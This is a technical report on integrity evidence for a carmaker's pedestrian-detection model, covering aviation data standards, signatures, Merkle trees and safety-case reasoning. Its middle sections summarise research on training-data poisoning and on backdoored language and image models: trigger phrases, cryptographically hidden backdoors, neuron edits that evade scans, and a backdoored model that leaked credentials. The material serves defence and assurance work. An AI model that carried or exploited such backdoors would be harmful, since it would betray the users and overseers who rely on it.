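Aviation has handled safety-critical data for decades. An aircraft's navigation computer relies on a database of runways, beacons and routes, and a wrong coordinate can make the aircraft fly into the ground. The data passes through a chain of organisations, from the surveyor who measures a runway to the company that packs the database for one type of computer. DO-200B, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-76A, covers how each organisation should process the data.

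The recipient first defines *data quality requirements*: accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The processor then works to one of three *data process assurance levels*, depending on how much harm bad data could do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a matching classification. It defines integrity as the degree of assurance that data has not been lost or altered since its origination or an authorised change, which is the first of the four meanings with a grade attached. Earlier ICAO rules also gave each class a numerical target and a length of CRC:

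| ICAO class | DO-200B level | Example | Former target for corrupted data | CRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 1 | Position of a runway threshold | 1 in 100 million | 32 bits |
| Essential | 2 | Position of an en-route beacon | 1 in 100,000 | 24 bits |
| Routine | 3 | Boundary of a flight information region | 1 in 1,000 | 16 bits |

The chance that a CRC misses a random error is about one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits, one in 17 million for 24 and one in 65,536 for 16. Each code comfortably beats its target for accidental errors, but doesn't protect against deliberate tampering. If the surveyor measures the runway threshold 50 metres from its true position, every later check will only show that the wrong value hasn't changed.

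The grading is less useful for training images, because a single damaged image hardly affects the detector, whereas a single wrong runway coordinate can be fatal. At the "routine" target, 40,000 of the 40 million images could be corrupt, and at the "critical" target, fewer than one on average. The greater risk is a mistake that recurs across thousands of images, such as labelling wheelchair users as background, and images with that mistake can still meet the corruption target at any assurance level.

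### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA took DO-200B's quality requirements as a starting point for its AI guidance. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. The requirements EASA asks applicants to write cover all four meanings. They address the data's origin, annotation, accuracy, traceability, completeness, representativeness and independence, and the mechanisms that prevent corruption in storage, processing and transmission.

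The guidance also links the data to the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to work. Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway in visibility of at least 3 kilometres, by day or night. Engineers record visibility and light as parameters of the domain, set the range for each, and derive data requirements from them, including for combinations such as poor visibility at night. Each image then needs values for those parameters so that someone can trace it to the requirement it supports. Signing a list of these values makes later changes detectable, but the visibility recorded for an image may still have been a guess.

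Under Issue 2, applicants should identify information-security threats to the AI system and its datasets that could affect safety, document how they will reduce those threats, and verify that the measures work. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking project list Part-IS, the EU's information-security rules for aviation organisations, among the related regulations.

EASA then proposed detailed specifications in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also requires attention to where the data came from. Article 15 requires measures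 against poisoning of training data and pretrained components, where appropriate. These requirements apply to aviation products mainly through aviation law, so EASA needs its own text.

In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human involvement, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) still described both this issue and NPA 2025-07 as proposals. The paper suggests that regulators ask how a manufacturer selected, labelled and protected its datasets and whether they are representative. Under its rule on tools, which resembles the existing one for aircraft software, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

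### Which tool answers which requirement

| Requirement | Found in | Meaning | What can answer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data does not change in storage or transit | DO-200B, EASA | Unchanged bytes | A hash, plus a signature against deliberate changes |
| Changes go through an approval procedure | EASA | Unchanged bytes | Hashes show what changed; a signature records who approved it |
| Every image has a label | ISO/PAS 8800 | Correct labels | A program that counts labels |
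| Each label is right | ISO/PAS 8800, EASA | Correct labels | Only inspection |
| Data covers the operating conditions | ISO/PAS 8800, EASA | Complete coverage | Inspection, with help from recorded dates and places |
| Test data is independent of training data | ISO/PAS 8800, EASA | Complete coverage | Hashes find exact copies; the rest needs inspection |
| Data is recent enough | DO-200B | Complete coverage | A timestamp limits its age; inspection shows whether roads have changed |
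| The source of each item is known | DO-200B, EASA | Trustworthy origin | A signature and a provenance record |
| Tools process the data correctly | UL 4600, EASA | Correct labels, if it is a labelling tool | Provenance identifies the tool; only tests show that it works |

Independence doesn't fit any of the four meanings well. This report puts it under coverage because a test set full of familiar scenes doesn't cover the unfamiliar ones the test is meant to represent.

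The public descriptions of the three AI frameworks don't prescribe a cryptographic method. The contents list of ISO's draft has no heading for hashing, signatures or cybersecurity, though the clauses could still mention them. UL calls its standard technology-neutral and, in an early description, put the details of security outside its scope. EASA's September paper mentions protecting datasets but doesn't name a technique. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, staff at the flight-simulator company CAE describe the requirements in EASA's proposal as high-level and technology-independent. The carmaker therefore has to choose SHA-256 and a signature scheme itself, and justify the choice in the safety case.

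### A million pedestrians at night

Suppose the carmaker requires its dataset to include at least one million images of a pedestrian at night. A program counts 1,200,000 images labeled both "pedestrian" and "night", and the data manager signs the result. The signature ties the count to that exact dataset but doesn't confirm that the labels are correct.

An independent assessor therefore chooses 400 of the 1,200,000 images at random. The carmaker sends each image with its path through the Merkle tree, so it can't substitute a better picture for one she has chosen. She finds that 60 of the 400, or 15%, actually show dusk, a tunnel or no pedestrian at all. She estimates the true number at 1,020,000, but with a sample this small, the 95% range runs from about 978,000 to 1,062,000, so she can't tell whether the requirement is met.

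With 2,000 images and the same share of errors, the bottom of the range would rise to just over one million. The Merkle paths would take up less than 2 MB, and she would need about three hours to look at all the images at five seconds each.

She also reads the delivery records, which show that 900,000 of the night images came from one city with bright street lighting. There are enough images and their origin is genuine, but few show pedestrians on dark country roads. The carmaker's safety engineers have to rewrite the requirement to include those roads and send the camera cars out again.

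## Why an unaltered model may still be trained on bad data

The assessor found the tunnels and the dusk scenes by looking at the pictures. Every Merkle path she checked was correct. A carmaker that wanted to save her fee might argue like this instead:

1. The digest of the images on the training cluster matches the one in the manifest.
2. The signature on the manifest is valid.
3. The signer, the carmaker's data manager, is competent and honest.
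4. Therefore the training data is clean, meaning free of poisoning and of serious labelling errors.

Steps 1 and 2 establish that the cluster read the same bytes that the data manager signed. Step 3 makes it likely that she believed the data was good. Step 4 also requires that the data was clean when somebody first hashed it. No later check can establish this, because every later check only compares the data with that first digest. If 250 labels were wrong then, every exact copy has the same errors and passes verification, and correcting the labels would make verification fail.

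The data manager's reputation is a reason to trust the dataset only to the extent that she could inspect it. With 40 million images, she probably relied on automatic counts, a small sample and the contractor's word, so her signature, though honest, also covers any bad data they missed.

### Three datasets that pass every check

An attacker can poison training images before a carmaker receives them. For example, the carmaker might buy two million street scenes from a supplier that gathered some of them from public photo sites, where an attacker had uploaded doctored scenes months earlier. The supplier hashes and signs the collection, and the carmaker's verification succeeds because the files haven't changed since they were signed. The record of origin is also accurate, since the images did come from that supplier.

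The second case has no attacker. The contractor signs a statement that its staff labelled every image according to version 12 of the guideline. That statement is true as well, but version 12 omitted wheelchair users, so the labels are wrong.

The third is an insider on the data team who is allowed to sign. He relabels several hundred pedestrians as background, then builds the Merkle tree and signs the root. If he had changed the labels after signing, the cluster would have rejected the data. The hijacked TanStack build similarly produced valid records for malicious packages.

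Signing earlier helps against the insider. If the contractor signs its labels on delivery, anyone can compare the contractor's hash tree with the insider's and find the changed leaves. But a corrupt employee at the contractor could still alter the labels before delivery. Data has to exist before anyone can hash it, so early signing shortens the unprotected period but can't remove it.

### What ordinary testing finds

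The carmaker could instead test whether the finished detector behaves well. This catches honest mistakes if someone labels the test images independently. With wheelchair users correctly marked in the test set, the carmaker can see when a detector finds only 75% of them.

Testing a model on random inputs works badly for finding backdoors. If the attacker's trigger appears by chance in one road image in ten million, a test on a million random images has only about a 10% chance of including it. The attacker can also choose an even rarer trigger.

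An attacker may also need very little bad data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They used three random seeds for each combination and trained 72 models in total.

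None of the attacks tested with 100 poisoned documents succeeded, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, but they worked about equally well on both. After the trigger, the perplexity of the models' text rose by more than 200. A rise of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text.

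The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two further experiments. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. In the other, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished chat model so that it would obey harmful requests. They mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data, but note that its feasibility has been studied less.

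All of these were language models, and writing gibberish is simple to learn, so 250 images may not be enough to poison a pedestrian detector. If they were enough, one image in 160,000 would be poisoned. An assessor who looked at 2,000 random images would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, she would need to look at about 480,000 images, which would take nearly 670 hours at five seconds each. A carmaker could afford that, but the assessor would also have to recognise the poisoned image, and Shumailov and colleagues planted their backdoor using only genuine images with correct labels.

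### Backdoors that hide behind cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors escape every feasible test if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They describe two kinds of backdoor construction. In both, the attacker is the party that trains the model, such as a company that a bank hires to build a classifier for loan applications.

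The first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature from the attacker, who can hide one in tiny changes to the input. Without the attacker's key, a tester can't feasibly find any input on which the altered model and the original differ. This guarantee applies only to testers who run the model without looking inside it.

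The second kind withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proofs cover two simple types of model, those built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. They don't cover a deep network like the detector, and the paper left open whether similar backdoors exist for other popular training methods.

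In that second kind of attack, the training data is clean. Even a carmaker that had proved its dataset flawless could receive a backdoored model from a dishonest training company. An assessor who repeated the training run with the company's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the randomness, or that several parties generate it together. In the earlier plan for a full rerun, the assessor should therefore choose the seed before training starts.

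A labelling contractor has much less power than a trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attacks through poisoned data alone would probably fail to be undetectable in their sense. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about the rule that decides which inputs set off the backdoor. If this rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker's training procedure has learned it from those examples, so a defender with an equally large labelled sample can learn it by running the same procedure. For the same reason, an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When Kaneko made the rule cryptographically hard, the attack and the defence both did no better than chance.

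The proof doesn't help anyone notice a backdoor, because the defender first needs labelled examples of the trigger. It does give the carmaker a reason to keep its archived dataset, which can supply as many examples as the attacker used once an investigator identifies the labels the contractor falsified.

### How good detection has become

Most real attackers wouldn't need this mathematics. On 6 October 2026, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* demonstrated a backdoored language model with 7 billion parameters. When the company, which sells security testing for AI, ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it leaked a project's credentials as soon as the trigger phrase appeared. "Abliterated" models are copies altered to stop them refusing requests, and people often download them without checking what else has changed. The original developer's signature can't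 authenticate such a copy, because the user wants weights that differ from the ones the developer signed. A single demonstration doesn't show how many altered models on public hubs contain backdoors.

Defenders have made progress too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models whose weights are available. The scanner uses three clues, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026):

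- Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to reveal them.
- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost in isolation, and its output becomes much less random.
- Rough approximations of the trigger often work as well.

The scanner extracts memorised text, looks for suspicious phrases in it, and ranks them as possible triggers. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, and Microsoft reports few false alarms. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and Microsoft doesn't claim that it finds every kind.

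Results for image models are less encouraging. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in pretrained image networks that stays inactive until a customer adapts the network by *prompt learning*, a lightweight way of fitting it to a new task. The trigger worked 0.1% of the time before adaptation, the same as on a clean network, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. The researchers tried six published defences. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned networks as clean. A third defence caught most of the larger networks but missed most of the smaller ones. Another suppressed the backdoor but left the network too degraded to use.

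These scans covered the network before the customer adapted it, when there was almost nothing to find. BadBone depends on prompt learning, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a carmaker retrains the whole network. Still, the carmaker should scan the finished detector as well as the supplier's file.

A backdoor is much easier to detect when the defender has a trusted earlier copy of the model. Microsoft researchers planted one in a finished model by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, a technique called Lazarus. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights. Compared with the originals, the implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes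 weights broadly. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

If an intruder edits the detector's checkpoint after signing, comparing it with the archived copy locates the change. The comparison is less useful against poisoned labels, because the network learns from them in the same way as from good ones, and there may never have been a clean checkpoint to compare against.

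### What integrity controls still achieve

The central point of a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on models with published weights is that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," as quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. In Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction, an extreme example, no tester can tell the altered model from the original by running them, but their digests differ. A signature can identify an artifact but can't establish how it behaves. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

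Checking in that order makes the tests and inspections more useful. The assessor's 670 hours would be wasted if the carmaker could show her one set of images and train the detector on another. With a signed Merkle root and a reliable training record, her conclusions about the images apply to the data used to train the detector.

The signature also narrows down when an attack on the stored data could have happened. If the data manager signed the root on 1 February, an investigator can focus on the people who had access before that date.

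Attribution may deter some insiders, because an engineer who relabels pedestrians in the dataset leaves a permanent record that his key signed the result. The deterrent is weaker if he can use a colleague's key or make his changes look like careless mistakes. Requiring a second person to compare the dataset he signed with the contractor's delivery would stop him more reliably.

The greatest benefit may come years later. Suppose that in 2029 the police tell the carmaker that an employee of its labelling contractor took money to falsify labels. The carmaker can follow its records from the employee to the cars:

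| Record | What the carmaker learns |
| --- | --- |
| Signed deliveries from the contractor | He labelled 12,000 images |
| Merkle trees of the dataset versions | Versions 5, 6 and 7 contain them |
| Provenance records | Engineers trained four detectors on those versions |
| Reports from the vehicles | 600,000 cars run one of the four |

Without these records, the carmaker would have to suspect every detector it had trained since hiring the contractor. The search can still miss a model if one of the four detectors suggested labels for its training data and nobody recorded that. The search also doesn't show that all four detectors learned a backdoor, since too few poisoned examples may have no effect, as with the 100 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Someone still has to inspect the 12,000 images, which takes about 17 hours at five seconds each.

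No public recall of a poisoned model seems to be on record, but there is a comparable case in ordinary software. In October 2026, someone published a tampered version of an extension that connects Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to text editors. The company behind Cursor, one of the affected editors, found that its marketplace had offered the bad version, 2.1.313, for about 11 hours and that it had affected at most 5,000 users. The company planned to contact them directly, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).

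The carmaker can identify its 600,000 cars just as precisely, but it may have nothing safe to send them. Users of a tampered extension can usually go back to the previous version. If the falsified labels were already in version 5 of the dataset, the spare detector stored in each car may have been trained on them too. The carmaker then has to remove or correct the suspect labels, train for six days, convert the result and repeat all the tests. Meanwhile, its safety engineers have to decide whether the cars are safer with the suspect detector or with none.

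## How much signatures and attestations support a safety argument

The records that trace falsified labels to 600,000 cars also belong in the safety case for emergency braking. They bear most directly on the claim that the model running in the vehicle is the one the test laboratory validated. That claim has five premises, and there are reasons to doubt each of them:

| Premise | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
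| --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory recorded the digest of the model it validated | A signed test report that lists 9f2c...71e0 | A script copied the digest from the manifest while the laboratory tested another file |
| The release team had permission to sign, and nobody else has its key | The team's certificate, a log of key use and a timestamp | A thief copied the key and nobody has noticed |
| Conversion preserved the model's behaviour | The conversion record and the comparison on a million images | The images leave out the conditions in which the two models differ |
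| The car checked the file when loading it | The start-up log | An attacker controls the program that writes the log |
| The weights stayed intact in memory | Error-correcting memory and repeated hashing | The network uses a flipped bit before the next hash |

The laboratory tested the 50 MB file itself, so the conversion premise matters only if the safety argument uses results from the checkpoint or if the vehicle's software recompiles the model.

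Carmakers have in the past tested something other than the product they sold. Toyota Industries disclosed in January 2024 that it had measured the horsepower of three diesel engines using control units with non-production software (Deka and Sarkar, 2026, *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*). If the certification report had listed that software's digest, an inspector could have compared it with the digest of the software in a production engine.

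*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters (reasons to believe a claim is false) from *undercutting* defeaters (reasons only to doubt it). A start-up log with the wrong digest would rebut the claim about which model is running. An unnoticed theft of the signing key would undercut that claim, because the signature looks the same whether or not the key has been stolen.

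According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers can show that a defeater doesn't apply, reduce the risk, or accept what remains as a *residual doubt*. They might accept the detector's ten-second gap between memory hashes as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording such decisions. Its 16 items, derived from 46 papers, include who raised the defeater, why it matters, what risk remains and what should prompt another review. A card for the copied key could require a new review whenever someone with access to the key leaves the company. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards in two case studies but not yet tested them with users.

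### From the running model back to its data

The claim that the cluster trained the detector on the dataset "pedestrians v7" has weaker cryptographic support. The signed training record lists the dataset's Merkle root, but the strongest reason for doubt is that the training script may also have read images that the record omits. An independent assessor can remove most of that doubt by repeating the training, but the main evidence is then the repeated training rather than the digests.

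Supporting the claim that D is fit for purpose requires inspecting the images and labels, and the digests only identify which files somebody inspected. The strongest defeaters of the claim are labels that were already wrong when they were first hashed, and a lack of images from conditions such as dark country roads.

### What a valid signature does to the odds

A hypothetical calculation shows the difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone altered the detector after the release team signed it, and a separate 1% chance that someone poisoned its training data beforehand. Suppose also that 1% of alterations pass verification because the attacker has a stolen key, and that unaltered files always pass.

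In a million such releases, 10,000 would be altered, and 100 of those would pass. All 990,000 unaltered ones would pass too. So after a successful check, the chance of an alteration is

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Poisoned releases pass exactly as often as clean ones, so the chance of poisoning is still 1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend asking how well a piece of evidence E separates a claim C from its opposite. One of their measures comes from the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

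log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ].

A valid signature scores log₁₀(1 / 0.01) = 2 for the claim that nobody altered the detector. It scores log₁₀(1 / 1) = 0 for the claim that nobody poisoned the detector's data, so it is irrelevant to that claim.

The reduction in the first doubt depends almost entirely on how many alterations pass:

| Alterations that pass | Chance of alteration after a valid signature | Chance of poisoning | Chance of either |
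| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 1% | 1.50% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 1% | 1.10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 1.00% |

Once the pass rate is down to 1%, protecting the key further hardly changes the last column. On these numbers, the carmaker should next spend money on inspecting images.

The 1% pass rate is the share of alterations made by someone who has the key, and it is hard to justify. Even the share of all keys that have been stolen would be difficult to estimate, because nobody can count undiscovered thefts. The pass rate also depends on who chooses to attack. An attacker without the key has little reason to alter a file that the car will reject, so those who go ahead are more likely than average to have it. Insiders who can access the stored model may also be able to access the signing system.

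The figure also combines accidents with attacks. If 90% of alterations are accidents, which never come with a forged signature, and 10% of attackers have the key, then 1% of all alterations pass the signature check, compared with 10% of those made by attackers.

In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) designed a program that checks signed evidence before a release, and they assume that nobody has compromised the keys. That assumption is reasonable for testing the program's logic, but a safety case that makes it should list it as a residual doubt.

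### Is a signed test report better evidence?

A signed report is better evidence of what the laboratory said than an unsigned one. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For a pedestrian detector, the measured claim might be that the laboratory counted 9,910 detections among 10,000 pedestrians, and the useful claim that the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for emergency braking. The signature supports only the measured claim. To support the useful claim, the safety case must separately argue that the test images resemble real roads and that missing 90 of 10,000 pedestrians is acceptable.

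If a laboratory lies in a signed report, the signature makes it harder for the laboratory to deny writing the report but doesn't correct the numbers. From 2000, Takata gave carmakers false test reports that concealed ruptures in its airbag inflators. Takata's signature on those reports would have been valid because Takata did issue them.

Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature doesn't show that a statement includes every relevant fact. They work for JFrog, which sells software for managing and securing software releases, but here they are stating a limit of signed evidence. A laboratory could run a test five times and mislead the carmaker by signing only the best result, even if that result is accurate. To prevent this, the carmaker can require the laboratory to sign the test plan, including the number of runs, before receiving the model.

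Even a complete and truthful report on the right file may not be enough to show that a model is safe. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected the official emissions test and used the full emissions controls only during it. The test measurements were real, and Deka and Sarkar conclude that no comparison of documents could have exposed the problem. A detector with a backdoor could likewise pass a properly conducted test, and the car would then run exactly the model that the laboratory had validated, with the backdoor still in it.

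Deka and Sarkar examined 13 failures of compliance evidence in the car industry, made public between 2012 and 2024. None came to light through routine checks of documents. In seven cases the company reported itself, and the others surfaced through regulators, customers or outside researchers, internal escalation or an accident. The sample may understate how often routine checks work, because it contains only failures that became public. Deka and Sarkar acknowledge that a false certificate that a customer rejects on delivery rarely makes the news. They also work for a company that develops software for processing compliance documents.

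### Diagrams, counts and probabilities

Safety engineers disagree about how to show the strength of an argument. *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) represents an argument as a tree. Goals are claims, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions refer to evidence. For the detector, the claim about the running model would be a goal with the five premises below it, and the solutions could include the digest of each report.

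AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, provides GSN patterns for machine learning that cover safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *E-LENS* (2025) describes similar patterns organised in five phases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) mentions SMIRK, a research system for pedestrian emergency braking, which combines a GSN safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. These patterns are useful because they make engineers argue separately about the data and the model. But in GSN, a valid signature and a month of image inspection appear in the same kind of box, so the diagram alone doesn't show which better supports the claim.

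In *eliminative argumentation*, engineers list reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and try to resolve them one by one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a way to report the result as a "Baconian probability", written x|y, for x resolved defeaters out of y. If the carmaker resolves every defeater in the table of premises except the copied key, it reports 4|5, which keeps the open doubt visible. But the carmaker could add ten trivial defeaters, resolve them all and report 14|15, although the key is no safer. Critics object to the notation partly because it gives every doubt equal weight.

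Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), sets a stricter standard. The argument must be *indefeasible*, meaning that its writers have searched thoroughly enough to be confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. The smaller claims should logically imply the larger one, and a *side-claim* must explain why they are enough.

The detector's five premises don't yet cover everything that makes the running model the validated one, as the side-claim would require. All five could hold in a car that runs release 8's weights while the brake controller still uses release 7's threshold, so the argument needs a sixth premise about settings on other computers. The inference "The signature is valid, therefore the data is clean" would fail for the same reason, even before anyone assigned it a number.

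Assurance 2.0 leaves any numerical estimate of confidence until last. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments by changing the inputs in each method's own examples, and found that all 12 could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were also meant to make up for unsound arguments, so they check logical soundness separately first.

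*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a new method and says that it withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. But in one of the paper's own examples, confidence in a claim oddly falls when a separate analysis that found nothing wrong is added to testing. Testing alone gives 95% confidence, and the analysis alone gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubts multiply to 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. The paper then multiplies this by 90%, the confidence that the two really are independent and adequate, and gets about 89.5%.

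They also give a historical example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "a fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number might have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on calculated estimates of risk while engineers seriously doubted that the seals would work in the cold.

For the detector, a calculation is most useful for comparing options, such as better key storage and more image inspection. Putting "99.99% sure that nobody altered the model" in the safety case would be a mistake, because that figure comes almost entirely from the guess about stolen keys.

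### When one pipeline signs everything

If the training cluster, conversion server, test laboratory and release team each sign a record with keys kept in the same cloud account, a thief who gets into that account can forge all four records, much as the TanStack attackers used one stolen token to publish 84 packages. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Because of it, an assessor can't count the four valid signatures as four separate pieces of evidence.

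Suppose a forger needs both the laboratory's and the release team's signatures, and each key has a 1% chance of compromise. The chance that he has both depends on what the keys share:

- With fully independent keys, it is 1% × 1% = 0.01%.
- With both keys in one account that a thief enters with probability 1%, it is 1%.
- If one compromise in ten affects both keys, it is about 0.11%, nearly all of it from the shared part.

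The carmaker therefore gains more from moving one key to another system, with different administrators and a different login, than from adding a third signature in the same account.

Metal suppliers already issue inspection certificates with different degrees of independence. Under the European standard EN 10204, a type 3.1 certificate needs approval from the manufacturer's own inspector, who must be independent of the production department. A type 3.2 certificate also needs a countersignature from outside the company. Kobe Steel admitted in 2017 that it had rewritten data on inspection certificates for aluminium and copper, and by March 2018 it counted more than 600 affected customers. Deka and Sarkar compare Kobe Steel's certificates to type 3.1 because nobody outside the company had confirmed them.

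Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, defines five classes of independence for checks on software and hardware:

| Class | Who checks | Example for the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I0 | The same person or program | The training script reports its own accuracy |
| I1 | The same one, starting afresh | The script tests the model again in a new session |
| I2 | Someone in a separate role | Another member of the training team runs the test |
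| I3 | Someone who can't change the model or the pass mark | The carmaker's test laboratory |
| I4 | A separate organisation | An outside assessor |

The examples are only rough matches, because Koch wrote the classes mainly with AI coding agents in mind. But they illustrate that a second signature adds little if the same people control both the work and the test.

Separate organisations can still make the same mistake. If the labelling contractor and an outside laboratory both follow version 12 of the guideline, the test won't expose the missing wheelchair users, even though each signs honestly with its own key.

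### When valid evidence is out of date

A signature on a test report from 2027 will still verify in 2032, when the streets may be full of vehicles that don't appear in the test images. Evidence therefore needs an expiry date separate from the certificate's, and a list of changes that would invalidate it.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla show how much a signature check alone can miss. They created nine scenarios in which someone presents bad evidence or makes a mistake before a release. One program checked that each required record had a valid signature and a passing result, and that the release named the current policy. It stopped three of the scenarios, rejecting an edited result, a missing test and a release prepared under an old policy. But it accepted expired evidence, a result from a different deployment and a test that the model's own developers had signed.

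Their full program also checks who signed each record, how old it is, and which files and deployment it covers. It stopped eight of the nine. Because they wrote the scenarios themselves, this result shows which checks catch which problems, not how often the program would succeed in practice.

The ninth scenario is the most worrying because every check passes. A fairness test depends on a definition that nobody listed among its inputs, so when the definition changes, the old result still appears to match the new release. The same could happen with the detector if an engineer changes the script that decides whether two boxes overlap enough and the test record doesn't list that script.

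Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public projects that use DVC, a data-versioning tool, to find out how common such omissions are. DVC reruns a step only when a listed input changes. In 3.3% of the changes, it would have reused at least one result even though the step's code or settings had changed, and this affected 31% of the projects. Steps that evaluate a model were the most prone to this.

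The researchers examined 40 of these cases by hand. They confirmed an unlisted input in 36, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. One project computes property values for the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, someone corrected a line in its evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of setting 1 as the minimum. The script wasn't on the list of inputs, so DVC would have kept the old evaluation. The maintainers added the missing scripts that August, and the researchers found no such problem when they replayed the next 141 changes.

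Automatically adding all the code that a step imports reduced the affected changes from 3.3% to 0.4%, and raised the share of steps that had to run again only from 16.6% to 18.4%. A carmaker may be more careful than public projects, but it should still add imports automatically because so few extra steps have to run again. It should also list the test images, the labelling guideline and the vehicle's hardware, because analysing Python code won't find them.

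### Safety cases that update themselves

A written safety case can become outdated when a product receives new software every month. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes proposals, under names such as "dynamic assurance cases", for updating the argument as new evidence arrives. Signed attestations suit this because a program can check them. When the carmaker prepares baseline 2, the new detector has a new digest, so the program can mark every claim that relies on the old test report as unsupported until the laboratory signs a report for the new file.

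Such a program could also create false confidence if it marked a claim as supported whenever it found a valid signature. Koch's proposal avoids this by giving each source of evidence a fixed list of properties it may establish. A signed build record can show where a file came from, but the program must reject it as proof that the file meets a requirement. The carmaker could accept the training cluster's signature for "trained on D" and refuse it for "finds pedestrians at night". If one test of a claim passes and another fails, the failure blocks the claim. Koch has tested these rules only on prepared examples and doesn't claim that they make products safer.

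According to *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), which covers evidence that companies exchange about AI agents, a recipient who has an outdated assessment or can't check its status should treat the claim as uncertain rather than assume it passes. The carmaker should therefore mark the claim as uncertain if it loses its connection to the laboratory's server.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) combines evidence from development with safety indicators measured while the system runs. Confidence in a claim rises while there are no violations and falls promptly when one occurs. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method in simulation, on a component that detects construction cones.

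This rule would suit the claim that the detector rarely brakes needlessly, because needless braking shows up in the vehicles' reports. It would be dangerous for the claim that the training data is free of poisoning. A backdoored detector behaves normally until its trigger appears, so confidence in that claim would keep rising until the attack.
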